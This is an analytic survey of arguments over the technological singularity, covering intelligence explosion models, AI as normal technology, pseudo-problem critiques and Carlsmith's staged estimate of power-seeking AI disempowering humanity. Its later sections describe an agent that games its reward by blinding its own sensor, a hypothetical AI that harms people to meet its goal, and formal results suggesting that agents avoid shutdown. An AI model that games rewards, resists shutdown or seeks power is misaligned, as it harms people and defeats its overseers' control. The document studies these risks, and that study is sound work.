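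To include this worry in the growth model, suppose that doubling the level of software, A, multiplies research capacity by 2^φ instead of by 2. Research effort then grows as A^φ, and progress accelerates only if φ × r is above 1. This requires φ to be above 0.53 if r is 1.9, the top of the range that the twenty-two researchers cited, and above 0.83 if r is 1.2, the bottom. If φ is as low as Thorstad's examples suggest, there is no explosion.

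There are two good replies. First, a model that needs half the computing power can run twice as many copies on the same chips, which keeps φ close to 1 even if no copy is cleverer. The copies may duplicate one another's work, but λ already accounts for that. Second, the chess and Go results use Elo ratings, which are logarithmic: a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in those odds, so Walsh's point about scales counts against Thorstad's argument. Thorstad also wrote that nobody had offered a plausible measure with consistent exponential growth. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task an AI system can complete by how long the task takes a skilled human, is now an obvious candidate.

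Bottlenecks could lower r, because the effective r drops if research effort falls behind A. Thorstad writes that a single bottleneck could halt an explosion, but his own example doesn't support so strong a claim. In that example, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to tenfold. A tenfold speed-up that then levels off would fall short of Kurzweil's predictions but would still be an upheaval.

Thorstad's remaining reasons are not about the value of r at the start. Physical limits cap A, but they don't establish how high the cap is. His demand for extraordinary evidence concerns how probable an explosion is before anyone looks at the details. The commenter on *Summary* objects that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the long run, so it is not extraordinary to claim that such growth will continue. Kurzweil, as Fisher and Severini describe him, would add that individual technologies level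 off but new ones replace them in "a cascade of S-curves". Thorstad can answer that population growth also accelerated for a long time.

His objection to Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person is stronger. Turing is a single case, from the early days of computing when easy discoveries were plentiful. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent but much worse at designing computers.

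Thorstad thinks that doubt about an intelligence explosion weakens the case for acting now. If the danger is distant, safety methods designed for today's systems may not fit their successors, and later generations will be richer and better informed. He may be right, but his argument is about how fast machines would improve after reaching human level, and he doesn't say when they will reach it. People could also lose control to machines only somewhat more capable than humans, which would require much less growth than the hypothesis he attacks.

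### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, shifts attention from the laboratory to the rest of society. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. In a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they reject a tendency of both utopians and doomsayers to treat AI as something like "a separate species".

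They divide technical change into invention, innovation and diffusion, each with its own pace. Narayanan illustrates this with language models in slides of the same title for the World Bank. The models are the invention, and a product built on them, such as an AI code editor, is an innovation. Diffusion begins when individuals use such products to make simple apps, and continues as people adapt what they do to the new tool.

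Invention is slow where developers can learn only from experience in the real world. A driverless car has to encounter rare dangers on real roads, and its makers cannot rush that without hurting people. More research output may not help much either. In a later essay, *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "production-progress paradox", in which scientists produce far more papers without a matching increase in progress.

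Innovation is slow because a capable model still has to be made into a reliable product. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of benchmarks. Passing the bar exam shows that a model can answer exam questions, which is a small part of a lawyer's work.

AI spreads most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. In these fields, according to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, adoption runs decades behind what is technically possible. The essay describes software from the company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice, partly because it relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt such tools slowly. Organisations also have to change before they benefit from a new technology. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully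 from electric motors because they had to rearrange factories built around a central steam engine.

Scott Alexander, a writer who worked on the *AI 2027* scenario of a rapid takeoff, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that diffusion is already fast, because doctors and other professionals use chatbots without waiting for their institutions. A second, seemingly more serious difficulty is that an intelligence explosion needs AI to spread through only a few companies, whose staff build the tools and use them the same day, without a regulator's approval.

 
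Slow hospitals would not slow that loop. They would delay its effects on patients, which is a different matter.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept, and in the outline of *AI as Normal Technology* they call it "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They think intelligence matters less than power, the ability to change the world. People get most of their power from tools and institutions, so the right comparison is between a machine and people who have machines of their own. They therefore predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. These predictions are valuable because experimenters can test them without waiting for a superintelligence. A defender of the concept can drop the single scale of intelligence, as Chalmers did, and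 speak only of machines that beat people at most kinds of work.

Their policy is resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks whose form nobody can foresee. Against AI-written scam emails, for example, they would rather improve email filters than rely on every model to refuse to write them. They oppose keeping powerful models in a few hands because this concentrates power and creates single points of failure. Resilience works well if problems arrive gradually and people can learn from early failures. It would offer much less protection against a sudden, irreversible loss of control, so anyone who expects one will also want limits on development. The policy also allows ordinary regulation. A legal scholar notes in a Jotwell review that the argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

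In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor went further and denied that any threshold of capability will bring sudden impacts. That November they published a joint statement with several members of the *AI 2027* team, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. Their dispute is therefore largely about whether strong AGI will come soon.

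### LeCun and Marcus on language models

Other critics expect delay because they think the field is using the wrong method. In 2017 Dubhashi and Lappin called the chance of a singularity "exceedingly small", at least within the foreseeable future. They argued that nearly all recent advances needed data labelled by people and came in narrow tasks such as recognising images. Both points are now out of date, because language models learn mostly from unlabelled text and handle a wide range of tasks.

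Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has made a more durable objection. He argues that human-level intelligence needs a "world model", an internal model of how the physical world behaves that a system can use to plan. He thinks machines will have to learn this model largely from video and other sensory data, because text leaves out most of what a small child knows.

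His specific claims have fared worse. In a 2022 interview he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. He has also argued that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each word-sized step has a chance *e* of going irrecoverably wrong, and the steps are independent, an answer of *n* steps is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in a thousand, that probability is 37% for a thousand steps and about one in 22,000 for ten thousand. The arithmetic is right, but current systems check and correct their own work, so their errors are often recoverable. They now complete tasks far longer than the formula seems to allow.

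The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that neural networks can generalise reliably beyond their training data, and wants to combine them with explicit symbols and rules. In 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3, an early language model, a story about someone who adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. In GPT-3's continuation, the drinker dies. Later models handle the story correctly. Marcus's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* also looks premature in light of the years that followed.

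Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better, because language models still produce false statements in a confident tone. His case for hybrids is harder to judge. Leading systems now combine neural networks with program execution, search and proof checkers, which he can count in his favour. The success of such a system also doesn't show what a language model could do alone.

LeCun and Marcus still deny that language models alone will lead to human-level intelligence. Even if they are right, such intelligence could still be close. LeCun himself has suggested that the approach he favours might reach it in about a decade. Language models could also help researchers find the missing method.

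### What would count against this view

Some of these critics have said what would prove them wrong. In 2022 Marcus offered to bet that by 2029 AI would be able to do at most two of five things: follow a film, answer questions about a novel reliably, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Cooking looks like the least likely of these to be achieved by then, and converting proofs looks like one of the most likely.

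Human-level AI before 2045 would be evidence against Allen and Greaves, especially if it came without a deep theory of the brain. Walsh would have to reconsider if machines repeatedly improved their own learning algorithms and the gains did not shrink. Narayanan and Kapoor's position would be weaker if hospitals, courts and power companies handed important decisions to AI within a few years and got good results, or if AI clearly beat trained teams at forecasting and persuasion.

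Several doublings of software efficiency, each taking less time than the last, would be evidence against Thorstad's argument if AI systems did most of the research and the supply of hardware stayed roughly constant. A single fast year would not refute him, because he accepts that growth can be rapid for a time. Faster progress that came from buying more chips would not refute him either.

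## The case that it is a pseudo-problem

The critics in the previous section answer "no" or "not soon" to the question of whether a singularity will come. Others think the question itself is defective. If they are right, more evidence won't help, because nobody has said clearly enough what it would be evidence for.

It is understandable to suspect that the singularity is a pseudo-problem, because the term is vague and even its critics define it differently. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, blames the vagueness of AGI, superintelligence and the singularity for unfounded claims that range from cataclysm to utopia. Grba describes the singularity as a benevolent merging of human and machine intelligence, while Floridi (2022), in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, describes its believers as people who fear that machines will dominate humanity.

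### Three criteria and three types

Abramowicz (2024) makes the charge most systematically in *One does not simply create an AI issue*. He derives three signs of a pseudo-problem from the work of Karl Popper, who held that observation must be able to refute a scientific hypothesis, and A. J. Ayer, who held that a statement about the world is meaningful only if observation could verify it.

The first is a lack of empirical content. For example, "You will be fortunate this year" leaves unclear whether "fortunate" refers to money, friends or something else. The second is an inability to make predictions. Abramowicz thinks it is unscientific to ask whether it will rain tomorrow, but scientific to ask how probable rain is. The third is circular reasoning, in which a statement is true by definition and so adds nothing to knowledge of the world.

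The rain example is the wrong way round. "It will rain tomorrow" is easy to test, since everyone will know by tomorrow night. A 70% chance of rain is harder to test, because neither a wet day nor a dry one refutes it, and a fair test needs many such forecasts. Careful forecasts about AI usually come as probabilities, so they have the same difficulty.

Combining Popper with Ayer causes a more serious difficulty. Popper wanted to separate science from everything else, which he did not consider meaningless, while Ayer's criterion was about meaning. A sentence can therefore meet Ayer's criterion and fail Popper's. A single catch would verify "there is a three-eyed fish somewhere in the sea", but no number of failed searches would refute it. A forecast without a date can likewise be verified but not refuted.

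Abramowicz then sorts the disputes about AI into three types of pseudo-problem, which he takes from the Polish philosopher Zdzisław Cackowski. The ontological type rests on the assumption that artificial intelligence can exist and will differ significantly from human intelligence. The founders of the field conjectured in the 1950s that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Abramowicz infers that the description has to come before the simulation. But psychologists do not agree on what intelligence is, and philosophers agree even less about consciousness, so he concludes that nobody can deliberately build either.

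The methodological type rests on the assumption that AI research will reveal new facts about human intelligence. Abramowicz imagines researchers who create an intelligent machine by accident. They could not tell when or why it became intelligent, and they would learn nothing about the mind. A standard intelligence test would not help them. The Wechsler scale, the most widely used test for adults, measures only four factors, and he thinks existing AI systems could get full marks on it without convincing any philosopher that they were intelligent.

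The logical and grammatical type of pseudo-problem comes from the words people use. They say that a machine "understands" or "knows" something when they have seen only its behaviour. Others then ask whether it has the inner states that those words imply, and the discussion makes no progress because nobody can observe such states. Abramowicz puts these words in special quotation marks to show that he means only behaviour.

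His argument is aimed at human-like AI in general, so a critic of the singularity has to adapt it. The methodological type has little to do with the singularity, since hardly anyone expects one because it would teach people about their own minds. The logical type is much more relevant, because whatever is unclear about "intelligence" is also unclear about "superintelligence".

The ontological type depends on the rule that people must describe a thing before they can build it. Abramowicz himself softens this rule, writing that evolution produced intelligence by trial and error, so people might also create it by accident. Training a neural network falls between accident and design, since engineers choose what the system should achieve but not how. Abramowicz also exempts researchers who define intelligence by behaviour alone, as Chalmers does in his argument for the singularity. He says his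 verdict on building human-like AI holds only until someone adequately defines intelligence and consciousness.

### Adding zeros

Floridi argues that present and foreseeable machines have "the intelligence of an abacus, i.e., zero". He rejects the claim that machine intelligence is low but growing, because adding zeros always gives zero. A phone can beat a chess master without understanding chess, much as a dishwasher cleans plates without understanding dirt. In his view, AI is new in that it separates agency, by which he means performing tasks successfully, from intelligence. He expects machines to outperform people at more and more tasks without becoming any more intelligent.

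This argument works only if "intelligence" means something like understanding or consciousness. If it means the ability to solve problems, its value is above zero and can grow. Floridi anticipates this objection and replies that defining thinking this way turns the dispute into a linguistic one. He may be right, but a singularity would still be possible under another name. I. J. Good's loop needs a machine that can design better machines, and Floridi gives no reason why agency without intelligence couldn't do that task. The resulting explosion could be just as fast as one driven by intelligence.

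Floridi also calls belief in the singularity "irrefutable" because, like a faith, it is unconstrained by evidence. In the next sentence he calls it implausible. It is hard to hold both views, since evidence cannot make a claim unlikely if no evidence can count for or against it. Most of the essay supports the second view. Floridi grants that "true AI" is logically possible, but he asks believers to point to something in computer science that makes superintelligence even remotely plausible.

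Floridi's best-known comparison is with Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot, which orbits the sun between Earth and Mars and is too small for any telescope to find. Russell used it to argue that believers bear the burden of proof. But the claim that the teapot exists is meaningful, and almost certainly false. The same is true of a joke that Floridi borrows from *The Economist*, which noted that the average American turkey had grown from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30 pounds, and calculated that turkeys would be as big as people within 150 years. The forecast is absurd, but people can test it by weighing turkeys.

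Floridi comes closest to a real charge of meaninglessness when he cites Alan Turing's remark that the question "can a machine think?" is too meaningless to discuss. Yet he answers the question himself, saying that machines have no intelligence at all. He had some evidence for this in 2022, when he described the Turing test as a very low bar that no AI had cleared. In that test, a judge questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He had even promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal in a well-known version of the test before 16 July 2018, but none did.

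In a 2025 Turing test at the University of California, San Diego, judges picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human more often than the real person when researchers told it to adopt a human persona. This doesn't show that GPT-4.5 is intelligent, because Floridi treats passing the test as necessary for intelligence but not sufficient. But he now needs another test, because if nothing a machine could do would count as intelligence, the claim that "machines have zero intelligence" is as impossible to refute as the faith he criticises.

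### "Bullshit" and Habermas's tests

In *On the “bullshit” of the intelligent explosion and singularity discourse*, the philosopher Edmund Ugar (2025) argues that superintelligent machines are not feasible in the near future and that planning for them distracts ethicists from present harms. He objects mainly to the effect of singularity talk, and his summary of the argument uses the phrase "futuristic hype". The word "bullshit" also has a technical sense in philosophy. According to the University of Kent's *Learning from AI’s Bullshit*, Harry Frankfurt defined it as a statement made without concern for the truth, whereas a liar has to care about the truth in order to hide it.

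Neither sense makes the singularity a pseudo-problem. Frankfurt's definition is about the speaker's attitude, and a salesman who doesn't care whether his car is reliable may be selling a reliable car. Ugar's feasibility claim is about timing, so it could be true or false. It puts him closer to the critics who think the event is possible but not imminent.

*Talking existential risk into being*, a Finnish study by Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024), examines the argument that AI surpassing human intelligence is possible, perhaps inevitable, and could lead to human extinction if people fail to control it. The study draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished speech that aims at mutual understanding from strategic speech, which aims to influence people by means other than a better argument. Someone who aims at understanding implicitly claims that their statement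 is true (truth), that they mean it (truthfulness), and that it is right by the norms of the situation (rightness). A listener can reject the statement if any of these claims fails, and Westerstrand and colleagues think the extinction argument fails on all three.

"Alarmism, false expectations and pseudo-problems in the debate on the technological singularity" makes a conceptual case against the singularity. According to the paper, the hope of building an intelligent machine rests on reductionism, the view that the physics of the brain can explain the mind. Against this view, it argues that a legal system consists of laws, not matter, and that nobody could explain the 2008 financial crisis atom by atom. It also follows the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker in calling it a fallacy to say that a brain sees or reasons, because only a whole creature does. Finally,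 it draws on phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, to argue that thought depends on having a body and sharing a life with others.

Even if all of this is correct, it doesn't refute the extinction argument. People caused the financial crisis without having to explain it in terms of atoms, and engineers could likewise build a machine that designs weapons or breaks into computers without reducing either activity to physics. The fallacy also concerns parts and wholes, so it would count against saying that a chip reasons, but not obviously against a claim about what a whole system can do. Westerstrand and colleagues accept the practical point when they write that people could put AI in charge of the atomic bomb, and that AI would then be an existential risk. They add that humans would be at fault, which may be fair, but the system could still set off the bomb without understanding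 it.

Those who call the singularity a pseudo-problem also question the truthfulness of some warnings. They point to executives who warn of extinction while building the technology, but admit that motives are hard to establish and that some speakers are sincere. Self-interest can also lead people to play the risk down. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) compares AI companies to the tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. Motives are a reason to check a claim more carefully, but an insincere warning can still be correct.

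On rightness, Westerstrand and colleagues argue that only people who hold Western liberal norms and a utilitarian concern for the far future can accept the extinction argument. This is a reasonable criticism of some proposals for spending money on future generations. But a parent who doesn't want her children to be killed has reason to worry about extinction without any theory about the far future. In any case, a failure of rightness would show that people should not act on the argument, but extinction might still be possible.

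### Two sentences

The criteria are easier to judge when applied to particular sentences, such as "the singularity will come" and "by the end of 2028, an AI system will build its successor with no human involvement". Jack Clark of Anthropic gives the second a probability of roughly 60%.

The first sentence has little empirical content until the speaker defines "singularity". The singularity is already here by Sam Altman's account, but probably not by Vinge's stricter definition. Two people could agree on every fact about AI in 2026 and still disagree about whether the singularity has come, which is a good sign that their dispute is about what the word means.

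Defining "singularity" solves only part of this problem. Suppose it means that machines do ten years' worth of AI research, at the 2025 rate, within a single year. Observers could recognise the event if it happened, so the claim that it will happen would meet Ayer's criterion. But the claim gives no date, so even if the event had not happened by 2100, it could still happen later. The claim would therefore still fail Popper's test, as the claim about the three-eyed fish does.

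Arguments about the singularity can become circular. Someone may claim that a superintelligence would escape any form of control, then dismiss every system that fails to escape as not really superintelligent. This makes the claim true by definition, so engineers cannot learn from it what to expect. Chalmers avoided a similar problem when he refused to count a lack of capacity as a "defeater".

The second sentence has a date and describes something that people could observe. "No human involvement" still needs a clearer definition, since it can't reasonably rule out the people who built the power station. A reasonable version would be that, between the order to begin and the finished model, no person writes code, chooses experiments or repairs faults, and that the new model scores higher than the old one on tests chosen in advance. Auditors could check this from the company's records. There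 might be borderline cases, such as an engineer restarting a crashed server, but rain forecasts have borderline cases too and can still be tested.

The forecast isn't circular, since its wording doesn't guarantee that it will come true. It also doesn't mention intelligence or consciousness, so it doesn't depend on an agreed definition of either.

Clark's 60% figure makes testing harder but not impossible. If a sceptic gives the event a 10% chance and it happens by the deadline, the odds in favour of Clark's figure over the sceptic's are multiplied by six. If it doesn't happen, those odds fall to 0.4/0.9, or about 44%, of what they were. Either result would be evidence about whose figure is better, though not proof.

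### Measuring without defining

People often measure things before they can define them. They had good thermometers in the early eighteenth century, more than a hundred years before physicists explained heat as the motion of molecules. Similarly, researchers can time how long an AI system takes to find a fault in a program, and compare that with a skilled person's time, without defining intelligence. Abramowicz notes that people recognise intelligence in one another from behaviour and speech alone, and he finds it inconsistent to demand more from other beings.

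The ambiguity is real, however, and it affects other words besides "intelligence". In *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, Spiegel (2024) explains that computer scientists call a system an agent if it turns what it perceives into actions, even when people outside the system set its goals. Philosophers usually require an agent to have its own goals and to have deliberated about them. She thinks such ambiguities feed both fear and hope. A report that a company has built "autonomous agents" may suggest machines with a will of their own, when it describes programs that finish their work unsupervised. Such programs could still do serious damage, so many warnings require only the technical sense of "agent".

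A speculative claim can also be meaningful. Someone in 1890 who predicted that an aeroplane would carry a person across the English Channel within twenty years would have been speculating about a machine that did not yet exist. Louis Blériot made the flight in 1909, but the prediction had content before anyone could test it. The example does not show that sceptics are probably wrong about AI because they were wrong about flying. Floridi rightly rejects that argument, since the same reasoning would support a belief in immortality.

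This also answers Abramowicz, who complains that debates about the moral standing of future machines lack empirical content because nobody can predict a species' behaviour without observing a specimen. Yampolskiy, who takes the danger very seriously, concedes that superintelligent systems do not exist and that nobody can yet test their safety. He takes this to mean that the evidence is weaker than it is for existing systems, which describes the problem better than calling it meaningless.

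Philosophers who study the growth argument closely also treat it as a substantive claim. Thorstad rejects it because its assumptions about growth lack support. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but that rapid self-improvement that matters for safety is credible.

The usual way to deal with a vague concept is to replace it with something more exact. *The singularity overview and framework* (2012) does this with an "Explosion Thesis", according to which each AI creates a more intelligent successor, up to some point. The thesis is clearer than "the singularity will come" but still too weak, because a series in which the gains halve each time, which Chalmers considered, satisfies it without any explosion. The definition also has to include speed. *Can Intelligence Explode?* also distinguishes a speed explosion from an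 intelligence explosion, much as Walsh does.

Thresholds can specify both. One might be a month in which AI progresses as much as it would in a year at the rate measured in 2025. Another might be an *r* above 1 in the growth model of AI research. Neither requires a definition of intelligence, though researchers still have to agree on how to measure progress in software.

However, a threshold settles only the question its wording covers. If Clark's forecast comes true, progress could still slow down afterwards, so anyone who responds by announcing that the singularity has arrived has gone back to the vague sentence. The pseudo-problem charge is fair against that announcement, and against anyone who redefines "singularity" after each disappointment.

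The charge of being a pseudo-problem is also fair against confident descriptions of life after a singularity in Vinge's sense. If people cannot foresee anything beyond that point, they cannot foresee paradise or extinction. Good's argument avoids this difficulty because it requires only that machines improve quickly.

Sceptics can also be accused of raising a pseudo-problem. The claim "No machine will ever really think" has no date, and it can't be tested unless the speaker says what would count as thinking. People may not know for a long time whether a machine is conscious, and the answer could matter a great deal to how they ought to treat it. But an engineer who wants to know whether AI systems will be doing most of her work in 2028 doesn't first need to know whether they are conscious.

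## The case that a small chance is enough to act on

Several writers on AI think a catastrophe is less likely than not, some of them much less, but still want people to act now because the loss would be so large. They reason like homeowners who insure against a fire they don't expect. Their argument requires a probability of catastrophe but no date for the singularity, and some versions don't involve a singularity at all. Critics dispute both how supporters arrive at the probability and the size of the loss they multiply it by.

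### The expected-loss rule

The rule behind the argument is to act when the probability of a loss, multiplied by the part of the loss that acting would avoid, exceeds the cost of acting. Suppose an engineer gives a school's old boiler a 1% chance of bursting this winter, which would do $2 million of damage. A $5,000 valve would prevent half of such bursts, so it would avoid an average of $1 million in damage per burst. At a 1% chance of a burst, the expected saving is $10,000, and the school should buy the valve, although the boiler will almost certainly survive the winter without it. At a 0.3% chance, the expected saving is only $3,000, and the school should spend the money on something else. The valve is worth buying only if the chance of a burst is above 0.5%, so the decision depends on the engineer's estimate.

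Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gives the example of a cave that may contain a hungry lion. Even if the cave is empty, it is unsafe for anyone who doesn't know that, and it makes sense to stay out if the expected harm of entering outweighs the expected benefit.

Bostrom then applies the same reasoning to existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit saw a greater difference between the two wars than between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end a human history that could last another billion years.

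If a billion people at a time live on Earth for those billion years, there will be 10^16 more lives of ordinary length. Lowering the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million, is then worth 100 million lives on average. Bostrom also considers a future in which computers run the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. He gives that figure a 1% chance of being correct and calculates the value of lowering the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. His answer is a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, or 10^20 lives, but his inputs give 10^30, which is ten billion times as many. The slip doesn't affect his conclusion, and that is a warning sign, because a threefold change in the probability was enough to reverse the decision about the boiler.

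Bostrom calls the resulting principle, to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb "at best", because people have other moral aims. He also assumes that a life has the same value no matter when the person lives, and that creating a happy life is good in the same way as saving one. Many philosophers reject the second assumption and can therefore ignore the astronomical figures.

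### Acting before the evidence is in

The case rests on the probability of existential catastrophe as well as the astronomical stakes. Bostrom reports that people who have studied existential risk typically put the total for this century at 10–20%, though he stresses that these estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put it at about one in six, with AI contributing about one in ten. Surveys of AI researchers also yield percentages, though it is unclear how reliable these are. The long survival of the human species is good evidence that asteroids and volcanoes won't destroy it in the next hundred years, but it is a poor guide to the risk from new technologies.

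Bostrom also draws on work by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg about mistakes in risk estimates. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis contains a serious error, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the original figure. So being very confident that AI is safe requires a very reliable argument. The same reasoning applies to alarming estimates, because an argument for a 50% risk may also contain an error, and allowing for that will usually lower the figure.

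In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068. The comparison makes the case for early work on AI look slightly stronger than it is, because astronomers can calculate an orbit decades ahead, while safety researchers have to guess what future systems will look like. Olle Häggström, in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), calls it "epistemically reckless" to use uncertainty as an excuse to assume that broadly superhuman AI is at least decades away.

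The British scholar David Collingridge described the general difficulty, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Héder (2020) explains in *A criticism of AI ethics guidelines* that people who try to control a technology early don't yet know where to concentrate their efforts. By the time they know, the technology is everywhere and hard to change.

Controls introduced late can still work, as they did for steam boilers. According to Héder, explosions were common, and a single accident could kill from a handful of people to more than a thousand. American engineers drew up a safety code in 1884, legislators put it into law in 1907, and it saved thousands of lives without seriously slowing progress. But the engineers could learn by studying the explosions, which would be impossible after the irreversible first failure that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

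Still, the dilemma does not justify every early measure. Héder points out that regulation can keep new competitors out of a market, help established firms capture it, and delay useful products. If driverless cars prove far safer than human drivers, delaying them will lead to deaths they could have prevented. Early measures, such as independent testing and mandatory accident reporting, therefore make the most sense when they are cheap, easy to reverse or likely to produce knowledge. Collingridge himself advised people to prefer decisions they can correct later. His dilemma gives much less support to an expensive, permanent ban.

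### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) made one of the most explicit estimates of how likely AI systems are to escape human control and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with power, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy.

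| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
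| The problem grows until it permanently disempowers almost everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The 40% for disempowerment, for example, applies to a world in which AI systems have done about six times as much damage as Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith kept the figure for the third step low partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems, and because companies have reasons not to deploy systems they can't trust. In May 2022, about a year after making the report public, he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%.

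His estimate is not the probability of a singularity. He relied little on recursive self-improvement or a very rapid rise in capabilities, so someone can reject the intelligence explosion altogether and still accept his figure.

Some readers think the method produces too low an answer. People rarely give a single step more than about 80%, so dividing an argument into more steps lowers the total even without new information. At 80% a step, six steps give 26% and ten give 11%. People also struggle to imagine fully that the earlier steps have happened when estimating a later one. Someone who pictured a world that had already suffered a trillion dollars of AI damage might put the fifth step at 70%, which by itself would raise Carlsmith's total to 9%. A catastrophe could also happen without all six steps, for instance if researchers built dangerous systems out of curiosity despite having little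 incentive. Carlsmith accepts this last point, calls his figure a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

The forecaster Eli Lifland makes a related objection in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, which is that Carlsmith breaks down the path to disaster when he could have broken down the path to lasting safety. If safety requires that researchers learn to control these systems, that they do so in time, and that every developer uses the method, and each has an 80% chance, then the chance of safety is 51% and the risk is 49%. Caution about assigning high probabilities lowers the risk estimate in Carlsmith's framing but raises it in this one, so neither framing is neutral. Carlsmith tried a three-step version and also got about 5%, but he admits that he was used to thinking in six steps by then.

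The opposite objection is that multiplying six guesses only produces another guess. Carlsmith largely agrees. His low and high inputs gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also notes that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it, and that forecasts as specific as his usually turn out wrong. A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* observes that a narrow definition of the risk also lowers the estimate, by moving some dangers into another category.

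A rough guess of the risk can be good enough if every reasonable estimate leads to the same decision. A government with an effective and affordable safety measure should probably adopt it whether the risk is 1% or 40%. But a critic may think that even 1% overstates the risk.

David Thorstad, whose objections to the intelligence explosion appeared earlier, gives reasons for a lower probability. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) challenges the support for the third and fourth steps. Writers usually defend these steps much as Yudkowsky and Soares do, by saying that power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad agrees that power is useful but denies that AI systems will therefore seize enough of it to disempower humanity. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other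 people and the law.

Thorstad grants that training can go wrong. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head so that it could not see any. Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours to speed up its trials. Thorstad replies that language models understand human wishes far better than this example assumes. When he gave GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone, it refused on moral grounds.

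The refusal is weak evidence, since a model's answer about what it would do may differ from what it does when given tools and a long task. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower people would have no reason to announce it. His objection to mathematical versions of the argument is better. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a simple model, most ways of assigning value to outcomes favour keeping options open over being shut down. Thorstad answers that counting possible values doesn't establish which ones a system is likely to have. For example, there are many more ways to harm an old lady at a crossing than to help her, but the number of ways doesn't make a decent person more likely to harm her.

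How much this should lower the estimate depends on how well training selects a system's goals. If Thorstad persuaded someone to cut the probability of the third step to 10% and the fourth to 20%, Carlsmith's total would fall to about 0.4%, or one in 250. That is a large reduction, but few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing.

### Pascal's mugging

In a story that Bostrom published in 2009, a mugger demands the wallet of the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal but has forgotten his weapon. Instead, he promises that if Pascal hands over the wallet, he will come back the next day and use magic powers to reward him. Pascal doesn't believe him but can't be absolutely certain he is lying. The mugger keeps raising the reward until even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of getting it is worth more, on average, than the wallet. By the expected-loss rule, it seems that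 Pascal should hand over the wallet. Eliezer Yudkowsky had named this puzzle "Pascal's mugging" two years earlier.

Critics say the case for acting on AI has the same structure. They argue that if 10^52 lives are at stake, almost any probability above zero is enough to justify action, and nobody needs to produce evidence.

One response to the mugger is that larger promises deserve less belief, so a reward a thousand times bigger may be a thousand times less credible. Another is to limit how valuable any outcome can be. Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a certain threshold, but then the result depends on how people divide up the risks. If a million independent hazards each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing disaster, there is a 63% chance that at least one does, but someone who dismissed them one at a time would miss that danger.

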